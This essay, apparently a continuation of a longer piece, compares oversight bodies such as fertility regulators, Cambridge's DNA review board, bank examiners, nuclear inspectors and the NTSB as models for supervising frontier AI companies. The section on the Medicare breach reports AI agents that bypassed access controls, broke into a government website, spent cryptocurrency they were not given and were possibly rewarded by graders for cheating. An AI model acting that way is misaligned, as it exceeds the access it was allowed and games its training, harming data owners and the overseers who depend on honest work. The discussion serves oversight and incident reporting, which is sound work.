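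For an AI company, these studies support appointing a few independent people whose knowledge matches the evidence they will review, but not filling a board with people from the AI industry, who may know the subject but be as willing to take risks as the rest of the industry. The benefits may also be smaller than in accounting, because a safety board has no comparably detailed standards to rely on. Accounting errors are also often discovered within a few years, while a safety board's mistakes may never be.

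### Internal audit

Directors could also employ people to check what managers tell them. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, the governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes an arrangement common in banks and other large companies. The teams that build models manage the risks day to day, and risk specialists advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and they report to the board instead of management.

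A 2002 case shows why the reporting line matters. Cynthia Cooper, who led internal audit at the telecommunications company WorldCom, was investigating suspicious accounting entries when the chief financial officer asked her to postpone. She went to the chair of the board's audit committee instead, and her team exposed about $3.8 billion in false accounting. If she had reported only to the chief financial officer, he could have ended the investigation.

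At an AI company, internal auditors could compare the safety tests in a board briefing with the computer logs of every test staff ran. If the logs show 100 tests and the briefing covers 95, a director can ask about the other five without any training in AI. Internal auditors could also take reports from employees who think managers are hiding a problem, so that bad news could reach the board without passing through the chain of briefings.

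Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that it helps only if the auditors can recognize bad practice, and that managers can capture it. The board should therefore hire the chief auditor and set their pay. Company shares would be a poor form of pay because the auditor would gain from a profitable release. The auditors would still face the same shortage of specialists as everyone else, and they could not judge from a complete list of tests whether the tests were any good. They also can't make a board act, and if directors read a damning report and approved the model anyway, the auditors would normally have to keep the report confidential.

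## Lay-led boards in biology and medicine

An AI company can choose any mix of specialists and laypeople for its safety board, but British law restricts the mix on the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility treatment and research on human embryos. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* bars three groups from serving as its chair or deputy chair: doctors, people who have worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, and people who have helped commission or fund research that uses them. People from these groups must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members. On an authority of 14, that means four or five members from these groups and nine or ten laypeople.

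Practitioners therefore have enough seats to be heard but can't win a vote alone. HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) protect this balance at meetings, where only a third of members have to attend. If most of those present are practitioners, the chair can refuse to hold a vote.

Lay members may still know a lot about the subject. A professor of medical law can qualify, and so can a biologist who has never worked with embryos. The authority also has a scientific committee, on which up to six authority members vote and up to eleven outside experts advise without voting. Lay control is weaker on this committee, where five of the six voting members listed by HFEA (2025) were doctors or scientists and the other was a sociologist of reproduction. The committee mainly makes recommendations, but it also decides some questions about which laboratory processes clinics may use.

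Clinics and researchers need a licence from the authority to create or store embryos, and working without one is a crime. Staff handle routine licences, while a committee handles complex or controversial ones. The authority has refused to allow treatments that doctors were able and willing to provide. In 2002 it would not let the Whitaker family choose an embryo whose tissue matched their sick son's. It thought that testing might harm an embryo, and that this risk was justified only if the embryo itself could benefit. The Whitakers went to Chicago for treatment and had a child with matching tissue in 2003. The authority relaxed its rule in 2004, after reviewing the evidence on the risk of testing.

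### Mitochondrial donation

The authority's best-known decision concerned mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Mitochondria have a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, and faults in it can cause severe or fatal disease. In one form of *mitochondrial donation*, doctors fertilize an egg from the mother and an egg from a donor. They then remove the nuclear DNA from the donor's egg and replace it with the parents' nuclear DNA. The child gets nearly all of its genes from its parents but most of its mitochondria from the donor.

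| Date | Step | Who made the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2014 | Three reviews of safety and effectiveness | A panel of scientists |
| 2012–2013 | Survey, workshops, open meetings and a questionnaire | Members of the public, whose views the HFEA reported to ministers |
| February 2015 | Votes of 382 to 128 in the House of Commons and 280 to 48 in the House of Lords | Parliament |
| Late 2016 | A fourth scientific review, then approval for cautious use | The panel, then the lay-majority authority |
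| March 2017 | Licence for a clinic in Newcastle | The licence committee |
| From 2018 | Approval of individual patients | A committee of authority members |

The scientists reported that the evidence did not suggest the technique was unsafe, but they never promised it was safe, and they recommended further experiments. Someone then had to decide whether that was good enough for families whose alternatives were to risk having a very ill child, use a donor's egg or not have a baby. The decision was largely about how much risk was acceptable, which training in biology doesn't settle.

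The results of the public consultation depended on how the authority asked. People in the representative survey were generally favorable, while most who answered the questionnaire were opposed. Anyone could fill in the questionnaire, so it probably attracted people with strong views. An official who had seen only one of these results could have badly misread public opinion.

Parliament approved the technique in general, but each patient still needs permission. Three to five authority members consider each application, usually with a legal adviser and a specialist adviser in the room. The HFEA does not allow members to abstain. They have to decide whether a child would be at significant risk of developing a serious mitochondrial disease. The specialist can estimate the risk, but the members decide what counts as "significant" and "serious".

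In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported that 22 women had begun the treatment and seven had given birth to eight children, including twins. The share of faulty mitochondrial DNA in the newborns' blood ranged from undetectable to 16%, well below the levels that usually cause disease. The children were healthy or had treatable conditions, but they were still very young, and doctors will have to follow them for years.

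This is a good result so far, though a board of scientists might have made the same decision. Lay control may have mattered more in making it possible for anyone to decide at all. Since late 2015, the US Congress has used the annual budget to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications for this kind of treatment. American and British politics differ in many other ways, but British legislators could vote yes knowing that a regulator independent of the clinics would examine each case.

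### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

The HFEA had years to prepare for mitochondrial donation, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to improvise in 1976 when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for *recombinant DNA* research, which joins DNA from different organisms. Some of Harvard's own biologists thought this was dangerous. The laboratory would operate at P3, the second-highest of four levels of physical containment. At a public hearing, Mayor Alfred Vellucci asked Harvard's scientists to spell out their abbreviations because most people there were laypeople. "We don't understand your alphabet," he said in a recording presented in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*.

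The city council voted 5–4 to suspend the riskier experiments for three months, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also asked for a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists because the issue had arisen from a dispute among scientists and most of them had preconceived views.

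Sullivan instead named nine residents, including a nun who worked for a hospital, a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, a public health nurse, a university researcher on social policy and two doctors, one of them a specialist in infectious disease (Cramer, *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*). The board was therefore somewhat more expert than people sometimes suggest, although none of its members did research in biology.

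The board could ask the universities for laboratory plans and reports from their internal safety committees, and could hire consultants with Sullivan's approval. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. That is about two hours per witness, compared with the five minutes a US House member usually gets. Cambridge Day reports that members met twice a week for four months, operated like a jury, and cross-examined experts on both sides.

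The board set aside philosophical objections to genetic engineering and asked only whether the research endangered people in Cambridge. Scheffler (2025) writes in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the region's DNA rules, that the board wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". No scientist could have met that standard if the board had applied it literally, but the members unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the federal guidelines, with some extra precautions.

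One of these precautions required P3 experiments to use weakened bacteria that rarely survive outside a laboratory. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that the idea came from a study at the University of Michigan. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought the resulting rules were strict enough for the most dangerous class of experiments. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who now chaired the board, replied that the extra caution would be only a small burden on researchers. The members adopted a safeguard that experts had already worked out. They had to decide whether it was worth the trouble, but not exactly how dangerous the bacteria were.

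The rules burdened researchers more than Hayes expected. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city had forbidden work that was legal under the federal guidelines. Even so, scientists on both sides praised the board. The council had split 5–4 over the suspension, but it passed the new rules 9–0 in February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned experiments riskier than the approved class. It also set a fine of $200 a day for violations and let the health commissioner close a laboratory.

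Recombinant DNA research turned out to be much safer than many people had feared, and federal officials later relaxed their guidelines, so the board was right to let the research continue. But the case doesn't show whether nine residents would have stopped dangerous research that most experts thought was safe. The geneticist George Church, who worked in a Harvard laboratory at the time, told the Crimson that the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse. A lay board that learns a subject from witnesses can easily miss what the witnesses haven't considered.

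### What happened to the Cambridge rules

The rules nearly disappeared within three years. The city set up a committee to enforce them, but by 1979 so many of its members had left that it could no longer do so. Scheffler found that the council had also accidentally repealed the rules in 1978, and that the repeal came to light only when the biotechnology company Biogen asked about opening a laboratory in Cambridge.

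Biogen then helped to revive them. It wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and neighboring cities that had never settled the question might have imposed stricter rules later. The company agreed to inspections, health monitoring and fees, but resisted a full public review of its permit every year because it was about to spend millions of dollars on the site and wanted a lasting approval. The council passed a revised ordinance in 1981, with Vellucci casting the only vote against it.

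By 2024, 90 communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Local oversight evidently didn't drive the industry away, although the universities were such a strong attraction that the companies might have stayed under much stricter rules.

Cambridge also did not have to rewrite its rules whenever the science changed, because its 1977 ordinance required researchers to follow the federal guidelines and any later amendments. Specialists elsewhere did most of the updating. Decades later, the city's biosafety committee was looking at experiments with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which did not exist when the original board met. This approach works only if someone competent maintains the outside standard.

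### One nonscientist among scientists

Most research on human subjects in the United States goes through an *institutional review board*, an ethics committee that can approve a study, demand changes or reject it. Federal rules require at least five members. They must include someone whose concerns are mainly nonscientific and someone with no other connection to the institution, though the same person can fill both roles. At a full meeting, the board can approve a study only if a nonscientist is present and a majority votes for it.

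A nonscientist could therefore hold up a meeting by leaving, but the scientists can outvote one who stays. Nonscientists also have to decide whether to challenge colleagues who know far more about the study. In 2003 Sohini Sengupta and Bernard Lo published interviews with 32 nonscientist or unaffiliated members. Most valued the work, but many said that scientists on their boards had ignored them or treated them with disrespect, and many wanted more training.

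Charles Lidz and colleagues (2012) observed board meetings at leading American medical centers. Community members served as lead reviewer less often than other members. They were more active in discussing confidentiality, which people can judge well by imagining themselves as patients. It is much harder to know whether they changed any decisions, since nobody can see what the same board would have done without them.

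Consent forms should be an easier test for a board's nonscientists, because a form they can't understand will also confuse many patients. Yet Michael Paasche-Orlow and colleagues found in 2003 that the sample wording that medical schools' boards gave researchers was usually too hard to read. Among schools that had set a maximum reading level, only 8% met their own standard. The nonscientists were well placed to find this problem, but their presence didn't fix it. They may have objected and been overruled, or they may have become so used to medical language that they no longer noticed the difficulty.

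Laypeople hold the chair and a majority of seats on the HFEA, and they held every seat on Cambridge's board. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the number of laypeople, because the boards also differ in their tasks and workloads. But they suggest that adding one layperson to an AI company's safety committee would probably achieve much less than the company's announcement would imply.

### Specialists who advise and officials who decide

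By contrast, when the FDA is unsure about a drug or medical device, it can convene an advisory committee of outside specialists, often with a consumer or patient representative. The company and FDA staff both present evidence, and the committee votes in public before FDA officials decide. Many of these officials are doctors or scientists, so they aren't laypeople in the HFEA's sense, but they answer to a politically appointed commissioner.

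FDA officials usually follow their committees' advice. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross (2019) found that the agency departed from 22% of recommendations made from 2008 to 2015, and that it was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those cases. But in a later study of drug votes from 2010 to 2021, Joseph Daval and colleagues (2023) found that the FDA approved 97% of the drugs that committees had supported and about a third of those they had opposed. The difference may be partly because the later study counted approvals that came well after the vote, when a company might have supplied new evidence.

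One of the FDA's most disputed departures from its advisers' judgment involved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which had succeeded in one large trial and failed in another. In November 2020, ten of the 11 voting members of an advisory committee said the successful trial was not enough to show that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, because it reduced deposits in the brain that might be connected with the disease. Three of the advisers resigned, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

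The specialists couldn't stop the approval, but their public vote showed outsiders that something unusual had happened. Congress investigated and criticized how closely FDA staff had worked with the company. A member of Congress did not need to understand the trials to ask why officials had overruled ten of 11 advisers. OpenAI's safety committee meets in confidence, so legislators get no such signal from it.

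FDA staff can also repeat a company's analysis of a trial instead of relying on its summary, because companies normally have to give them detailed data from each trial. Few overseers of AI can do the same. If the specialists who advise on an AI model see only the developer's summary, a public vote will mainly reflect their opinion of that summary.

### Acceptable risk and disputed facts

The HFEA and the Cambridge board could both leave much of the science to experts because their own task was mainly to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose a lay board will tolerate at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident. If experts' estimates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000, the board can approve the work without deciding which expert is right. If they range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50, the board has to decide which experts to believe, because some of the estimates exceed its limit.

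Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are like the second case. Anthropic called the risk from its own models very low, while Paul Christiano put the risk of losing control over AI in general at 4% for the next year. These are estimates of different risks, but a limit that the public would accept could easily fall between them. A lay board would then need a way to choose between experts, which better judgment about values would not provide.

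Other questions about AI suit a lay board much better. It could decide how much user privacy to give up so that a developer can look for misuse, or whether chatbots should act as companions for children. Experts can estimate the effects, but parents and users have as good a claim as programmers to decide which effects are tolerable.

Technical choices can also contain decisions about risk that nobody has pointed out to the board. For example, the answer scale in Anthropic's staff survey lumped together all odds below 50%. A board that received only the result would have accepted someone else's view of which differences mattered. A board should therefore choose its risk limit first, then ask the experts whether the test can detect a risk of that size.

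### Experts, refusals and release dates

The HFEA's experts are independent of the applicant in each case, but some have ties to the industry. One authority member on its scientific committee in 2025 was affiliated with private fertility clinics. The HFEA publishes members' interests and bars any member with a disqualifying conflict from voting. This is feasible when there are many clinics and most applications involve only one. There are only a few frontier AI companies, so an expert with no tie to the applicant may well work for a rival or hope to work for the applicant later.

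Cambridge could find well-informed critics inside Harvard, and much of the relevant science was public. Outside AI researchers may know the methods but not how a company's unreleased model behaved in testing. A lay board for AI would need at least the Cambridge board's right to ask for internal documents, and preferably a legal power to demand them.

The power to refuse a licence would help with this too. A clinic that doesn't answer the HFEA's questions can't begin treatment, so the delay hurts the clinic. Today, most AI developers can release a model while an auditor is still waiting for documents. However, the Whitakers got around a refusal by going to Chicago. An AI company could likewise offer a model from another country, and its customers would not have to travel.

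Time is a more serious difficulty. The HFEA approved the use of mitochondrial donation more than five years after the first scientific review of the technique. Even in four months, the length of the Cambridge board's hearings, a newer AI model could come out, so a board that started again with every model would always be behind.

The HFEA avoids this by making the slow decision only once. Parliament and the authority decided whether and when to allow the technique, and a small committee that usually meets every month now applies the rules to each patient. An AI board could spend several months setting the conditions for releasing any model that can attack computer systems without human help. A smaller panel advised by specialists could then check each new model within days or weeks.

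But new models vary more than patients, who all receive much the same treatment. A later model may have abilities that nobody considered when the board set its conditions. The panel would need the authority to send such a model back to the full board and delay its release in the meantime.

The HFEA could also proceed cautiously because it approved only 35 patients in about seven years. If the first births had gone badly, it could have stopped before many more families were affected. An AI model can reach millions of people on its first day, and nobody can recall its weights once the developer has published them. A board could get some of the same protection by first licensing a model for a small number of customers. That would reveal common problems early, but a rare catastrophic failure might not appear until many more people used the model.

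## Public inspectors and accident investigators

A licensing board sees a model when the developer asks to release it. Banks, nuclear plants and airlines keep running for decades after they get permission, so governments also employ specialists to watch them, with a legal right to see records, enter buildings and question staff. The leaders of these specialists may be lawyers or former political aides, and they answer to elected officials. METR's staff at Anthropic do similar work, but only because Anthropic invited them.

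A *resident inspector* is an outside official or examiner stationed permanently at the regulated organization. Accident investigators arrive only after something has gone wrong.

### What bank examiners do

Each of the largest American banks has a team of public examiners who work on it all year, often from offices in its buildings. They meet managers, read internal reports and compare the bank with its competitors. Managers can't withhold a document just because it is confidential or embarrassing.

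Examiners rate a bank from 1 (safest) to 5. When they find a problem, they usually issue a "matter requiring attention", which lists what the bank must fix and by when. The bank writes a plan, and the examiners approve it and track progress. If the bank is slow, supervisors can issue a public order, fine the bank, or restrict its growth, dividends and mergers. The ratings and most of the findings are confidential, so legislators rarely see them.

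Bank supervisors have already had to adapt to a fast-changing industry. They used to judge a bank about once a year, mainly by checking the quality of its loans. In the 1990s, as banks invented new products, supervisors began to look more at how a bank measured and controlled its risks. An examiner who knows how a bank should test a new product doesn't have to be an expert on every product. The same approach could help AI inspectors cope as technical knowledge goes out of date, although a company can follow good procedures and still be wrong about a risk.

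The officials in charge need much less specialist knowledge than the examiners. A board of seven governors runs the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which supervises many of the country's banks. Congress requires only one governor to have worked in or supervised community banks.

### Banks with more supervision and with less

It is hard to measure whether examiners make banks safer. They spend the most time on risky banks, so a simple comparison could make supervision look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by using differences between Federal Reserve districts. There are 12 districts, whose boundaries date from 1913, and the staff in each concentrate on its largest banks. In 2014 the largest bank in the St. Louis district had $26 billion in assets, while the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion.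 A medium-sized bank can therefore get a lot of attention in one district and much less in another.

Using staff time records from 2006 to 2014, Hirtle and colleagues found that banks at the top of their districts got more than twice the hours expected for their size, complexity and riskiness. In the 2019 version of the paper, the share of loans that were bad was 15–25% lower at these banks than at similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. If 2% of a comparable bank's loans were bad, the figure for a top-ranked bank would be 1.5% to 1.7%.

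The researchers also estimated that a 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9–10% fall in the volatility of a bank's earnings. This reduced the chance of failure about as much as adding 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would. Banks that received more supervision were no less profitable and didn't grow significantly more slowly.

Hirtle and colleagues worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks itself. They acknowledge that the top-ranked banks may have differed in ways the study couldn't measure, such as facing less competition. The comparison also excluded the very largest banks because they had no match. The study doesn't show how the examiners reduced risk, but Hirtle and colleagues suggest that outside attention may give a bank's own risk managers more influence. If so, an inspector at an AI company could do some good just by making it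 harder for managers to ignore their own safety staff.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studies what happened when supervision nearly disappeared. In 1983 the federal agency that supervised savings and loans, which mostly made home loans, moved one of its regional offices from Little Rock to Dallas. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the 48 supervision staff left instead of moving. Two field agents then had to cover almost 500 institutions. Visiting each institution once would have taken them about a year, even if each agent visited one every working day.

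The rules had not changed, but the affected institutions made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital than those in other districts. They became more likely to fail, and their failures cost more, partly because officials took longer to close the insolvent ones. In 1986 the agency sent in 250 staff from other districts for six weeks. Kandrac and Schlusche found, in an earlier version of their paper, that the extra risk-taking stopped after these examiners arrived.

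Texas also had an oil and property bust in the 1980s, which could explain many of the failures. But Kandrac and Schlusche found none of these patterns at similar institutions that had a different supervisor, so the loss of examiners probably caused much of the damage. The effect of a smaller cut is less clear. The case is also a warning that generalist leaders can destroy most of an office's expertise by moving the office.

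### Silicon Valley Bank

Bank examiners found problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9 and asked to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day.

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, reported in a review that April that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but didn't issue a formal finding until November 2022. They had also begun preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement under which the bank would fix its management problems, but hadn't finished it after more than seven months.

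The bank had tripled in size in two years and passed to a new team of examiners. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressured to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. Barr also blamed looser rules, which he had a political interest in tightening, and the Federal Reserve was reviewing its own work. But Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), also concluded that supervisors had been too slow to escalate.

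More expertise would probably not have saved the bank. Finance students learn early that bonds lose value when interest rates rise, and the examiners had full access and strong legal powers. They mainly lacked urgency. A generalist could have helped by asking why the bank had 31 open problems, but the findings were confidential. Leaders could also decide in advance that a serious finding still open after, say, six months automatically restricts a bank's growth unless examiners justify waiting.

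### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally stations two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. Its regulations give them "immediate unfettered access" equal to that of regular employees and forbid plant staff to warn each other that an inspector has arrived. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used the phrase "employee-like access" for access they grant voluntarily, whereas a nuclear operator that refused inspectors this access would break the law.

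Resident inspectors read control room logs, attend meetings, watch equipment tests and walk around the plant. They have technical training, but they call in specialists from a regional office to examine matters such as welds or radiation protection. This helps cover subjects the resident doesn't know well, as long as the resident recognizes when a specialist is needed.

To reduce the risk of capture, the NRC normally limits inspectors to seven years at one plant. The limit would have to be much shorter at an AI company, since Anthropic is less than six years old. But inspectors who moved every year would spend much of their time learning a new company's systems.

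Rotation may also come too late. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, interviewed staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York about its supervision before the financial crisis. One said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. So an inspectorate also needs people outside the company who regularly question what its inspectors report.

The five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decide its most important cases. The president appoints them with the Senate's approval, and no more than three can belong to the same party. They don't have to be trained in nuclear engineering, but they can get a second technical opinion from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which has up to 15 experts who are independent of the NRC's staff.

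In a 1956 letter, the committee doubted there was enough evidence to call a proposed reactor near Detroit safe. The NRC's predecessor kept the letter from the public and approved construction anyway. The next year, Congress wrote the committee into law and required it to publish its reports. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though very little radiation escaped.

Like the Food and Drug Administration's advisers, the committee can't stop an approval, but outsiders can see when officials depart from its advice. Its role may be shrinking, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce the committee to the minimum the law requires and focus its reviews on novel issues.

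### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

The NRC's inspectors missed one of the most serious safety problems in the history of American nuclear power. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the high-pressure water.

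GAO reported in 2004 that resident inspectors had seen warning signs, including acid deposits on the lid and clogged air filters. The inspectors did not know that these signs could indicate a serious problem, so they did not fully describe them to colleagues who might have recognized the danger. The plant's operator also misled the NRC, and in 2006 it paid $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had done so knowingly.

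The NRC had another chance to find the hole in 2001. After cracks appeared at other plants, it asked the operators of the reactors most at risk to inspect them by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait until its next planned shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until February 16, 2002.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the operator's costs had driven much of this decision. He also thought staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger, though the law let them act without it. The commission's chairman disputed these conclusions. But if the inspector general was right, the NRC made the same mistake as the examiners at Silicon Valley Bank by waiting for stronger evidence while the danger grew.

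Unlike the bank's failure, Davis-Besse also shows that inspectors with excellent access can fail because they lack knowledge. An AI inspector could likewise see an odd pattern in a model's test results every day without realizing that an interpretability researcher would find it alarming. Inspectors should therefore report unexplained observations to a wider group of specialists, even those that seem unimportant.

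### How the NTSB investigates accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticize the department. This independence matters because an accident can expose a regulator's mistake, as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes did.

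The NTSB's board has five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party. At least three must have technical qualifications, professional standing and demonstrated knowledge in accident reconstruction, safety engineering, human factors, transportation safety or transportation regulation, so it is not a lay board in the same sense as the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. But a lawyer who specializes in transport rules could qualify as one of the three, and the other two members need no relevant knowledge.

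The NTSB's own staff can't know every engine and aircraft, so they rely on help from the companies involved.

| Stage | Who takes part | What companies may do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting facts | NTSB investigators, with technical staff from the manufacturer, airline, unions and aviation regulator | Examine wreckage and data under an NTSB leader |
| Analyzing the evidence | NTSB staff | Submit their own written conclusions |
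| Deciding the probable cause | The board members, usually at a public meeting for major accidents | Watch |
| Recommending changes | The board members | Respond |

The NTSB bars lawyers and insurers from representing companies in its investigations. Nobody can use the board's conclusions about an accident's cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Companies therefore have less reason to treat an investigation as the first stage of a trial.

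Companies can still influence which facts investigators notice. Cynthia Lebow and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, warned in 2000 about these conflicts of interest and urged the NTSB to use more independent experts. Investigators can check some information against the wreckage and flight recorders, but they may not know that a company has left out a relevant document.

The board can respond when a company doesn't cooperate. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. Two months later, Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, told senators that Boeing had still not given investigators the names of the employees who worked on such panels. Boeing soon supplied them. That June, after a Boeing executive discussed the investigation with reporters, the NTSB cut off the company's access to the information investigators were gathering. Homendy had been a congressional aide,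 not an engineer, but she didn't need engineering expertise to see that Boeing hadn't provided the names.

The NTSB can't make anyone follow its recommendations. When it sends one to the Department of Transportation, the department must reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. The board's influence depends on the quality of its reports and on how embarrassing it would be if another crash followed an ignored recommendation.

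### The Medicare breach

AI agents have already caused incidents that an independent investigator could examine. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by October 16, 2026. Most happened in May or June, and the company found or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, an agent spent cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it.

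One of OpenAI's agents also broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents the government gave Parliament. On June 19, Australian time, the agent was researching medical spending for OpenAI. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it broke into the Medicare site and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

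| Period | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | OpenAI's security team found and documented the breach by the end of this period | Up to 54 days |
| August 12 to September 10 | OpenAI knew, but had not told the Australian government | At least 29 days |
| From September 10 | The news traveled from a public email inbox to the prime minister's office and the government's AI and cybersecurity officials | 9 days |

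OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of training and testing runs, which takes specialists and a lot of computing power. The later delays had little to do with expertise. OpenAI sent its warning to a public tip address, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Australia needed an official contact for such warnings and a rule about when a company must use it.

The documents became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. They run to almost 100 pages, and a reader needs no knowledge of AI to follow the dates and see who waited. The government's review is less useful to outsiders, because ministers published its 18 recommendations but not its findings. By contrast, the NTSB publishes much of its evidence along with its conclusions after a major accident.

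### Who must report AI incidents

OpenAI published its cases under a disclosure framework it wrote itself. Governments have begun to require some reports, but the rules vary by place and leave large gaps.

| Place | What developers must report | Deadline | Who receives it and what they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Under the code of practice, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm | The AI Office and national authorities; the office can demand documents and test models, and the Commission can impose fines |
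| California | "Critical safety incidents", mainly those involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's emergency services office; the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million |
| New York | Safety incidents, under a law due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | An office within the state's financial regulator |
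| US federal government | Nothing under a general AI law | None | The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and testimony about possible consumer protection violations |
| Australia | Nothing specific to AI yet | None yet | The government plans a regulator with power to impose penalties |

OpenAI signed the EU code, whose deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. If the five-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 17 at the latest, at least 24 days before it did. But the deadline would not have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner. Such a deadline can even give companies a reason not to look for incidents, so developers should also be required to monitor their agents.

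The EU report would also have gone to European officials, who would have had to warn Australia. California's law probably didn't cover the breach, since nobody was hurt. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Other incidents fit these categories even less well. OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on an abandoned German-language wiki, apparently without harming anyone. The Next Web points out that the EU code has no clear place for misbehavior that causes neither a security breach nor measurable harm. Yet such cases may be the best early warning of something worse, as acid deposits were at Davis-Besse.

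In aviation, people can report such near misses without putting their jobs at risk. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to send confidential reports to a program run by NASA, which does not regulate them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The Australian review asked the government to explore similar legal protections for AI developers and others who disclose incidents or near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

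The review also recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines and making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review itself created no new duty. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the new standards would require rapid notice of misaligned behavior, or behavior that conflicts with a developer's intentions. It was still unclear whether the Medicare breach had broken any Australian law.

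### What inspectors and investigators could do for AI

The EU's AI Office comes closest to having a bank supervisor's legal powers, but no government has inspectors permanently stationed at a frontier AI company. Such inspectors could start with fairly simple questions. After the incidents, OpenAI blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring for misbehavior to all reinforcement learning and evaluation runs. An inspector could have asked months earlier which runs the company wasn't monitoring and which agents could reach the internet, though judging whether the monitoring worked would have taken a specialist.

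Accident investigators would be more useful for determining why an agent misbehaved. According to Forlini, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio sees reason to believe that OpenAI's automated graders had rewarded agents for cheating. In the hospital data case, OpenAI found that its grader had marked some of the agent's responses correct and others incorrect. Blocking the internet may solve much of the problem if weak security was the main cause, but if training taught the agents to cheat, they may also cheat where the company can't block them.

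OpenAI's engineers would have to help investigators understand its training systems, as Boeing's engineers help the NTSB understand Boeing aircraft. But the company shouldn't decide which explanation is right, because some would require much more expensive fixes than others. AI investigators would also have an advantage over plane crash investigators, because they could put the model in the same situation hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. To do this, they would need the model and a full record of what happened, so the law would need to require companies to preserve both.

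AI investigators would have to work much faster than the NTSB, whose major investigations usually take a year or more. By then a developer may have replaced the model several times. The NTSB normally publishes a preliminary report within about a month, without naming a cause, and can issue urgent recommendations before the investigation ends. An AI investigator could do the same, but its leaders would have to be willing to recommend precautions before the specialists were sure what had gone wrong.

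## Certification by the regulated firm, and simple limits as a check

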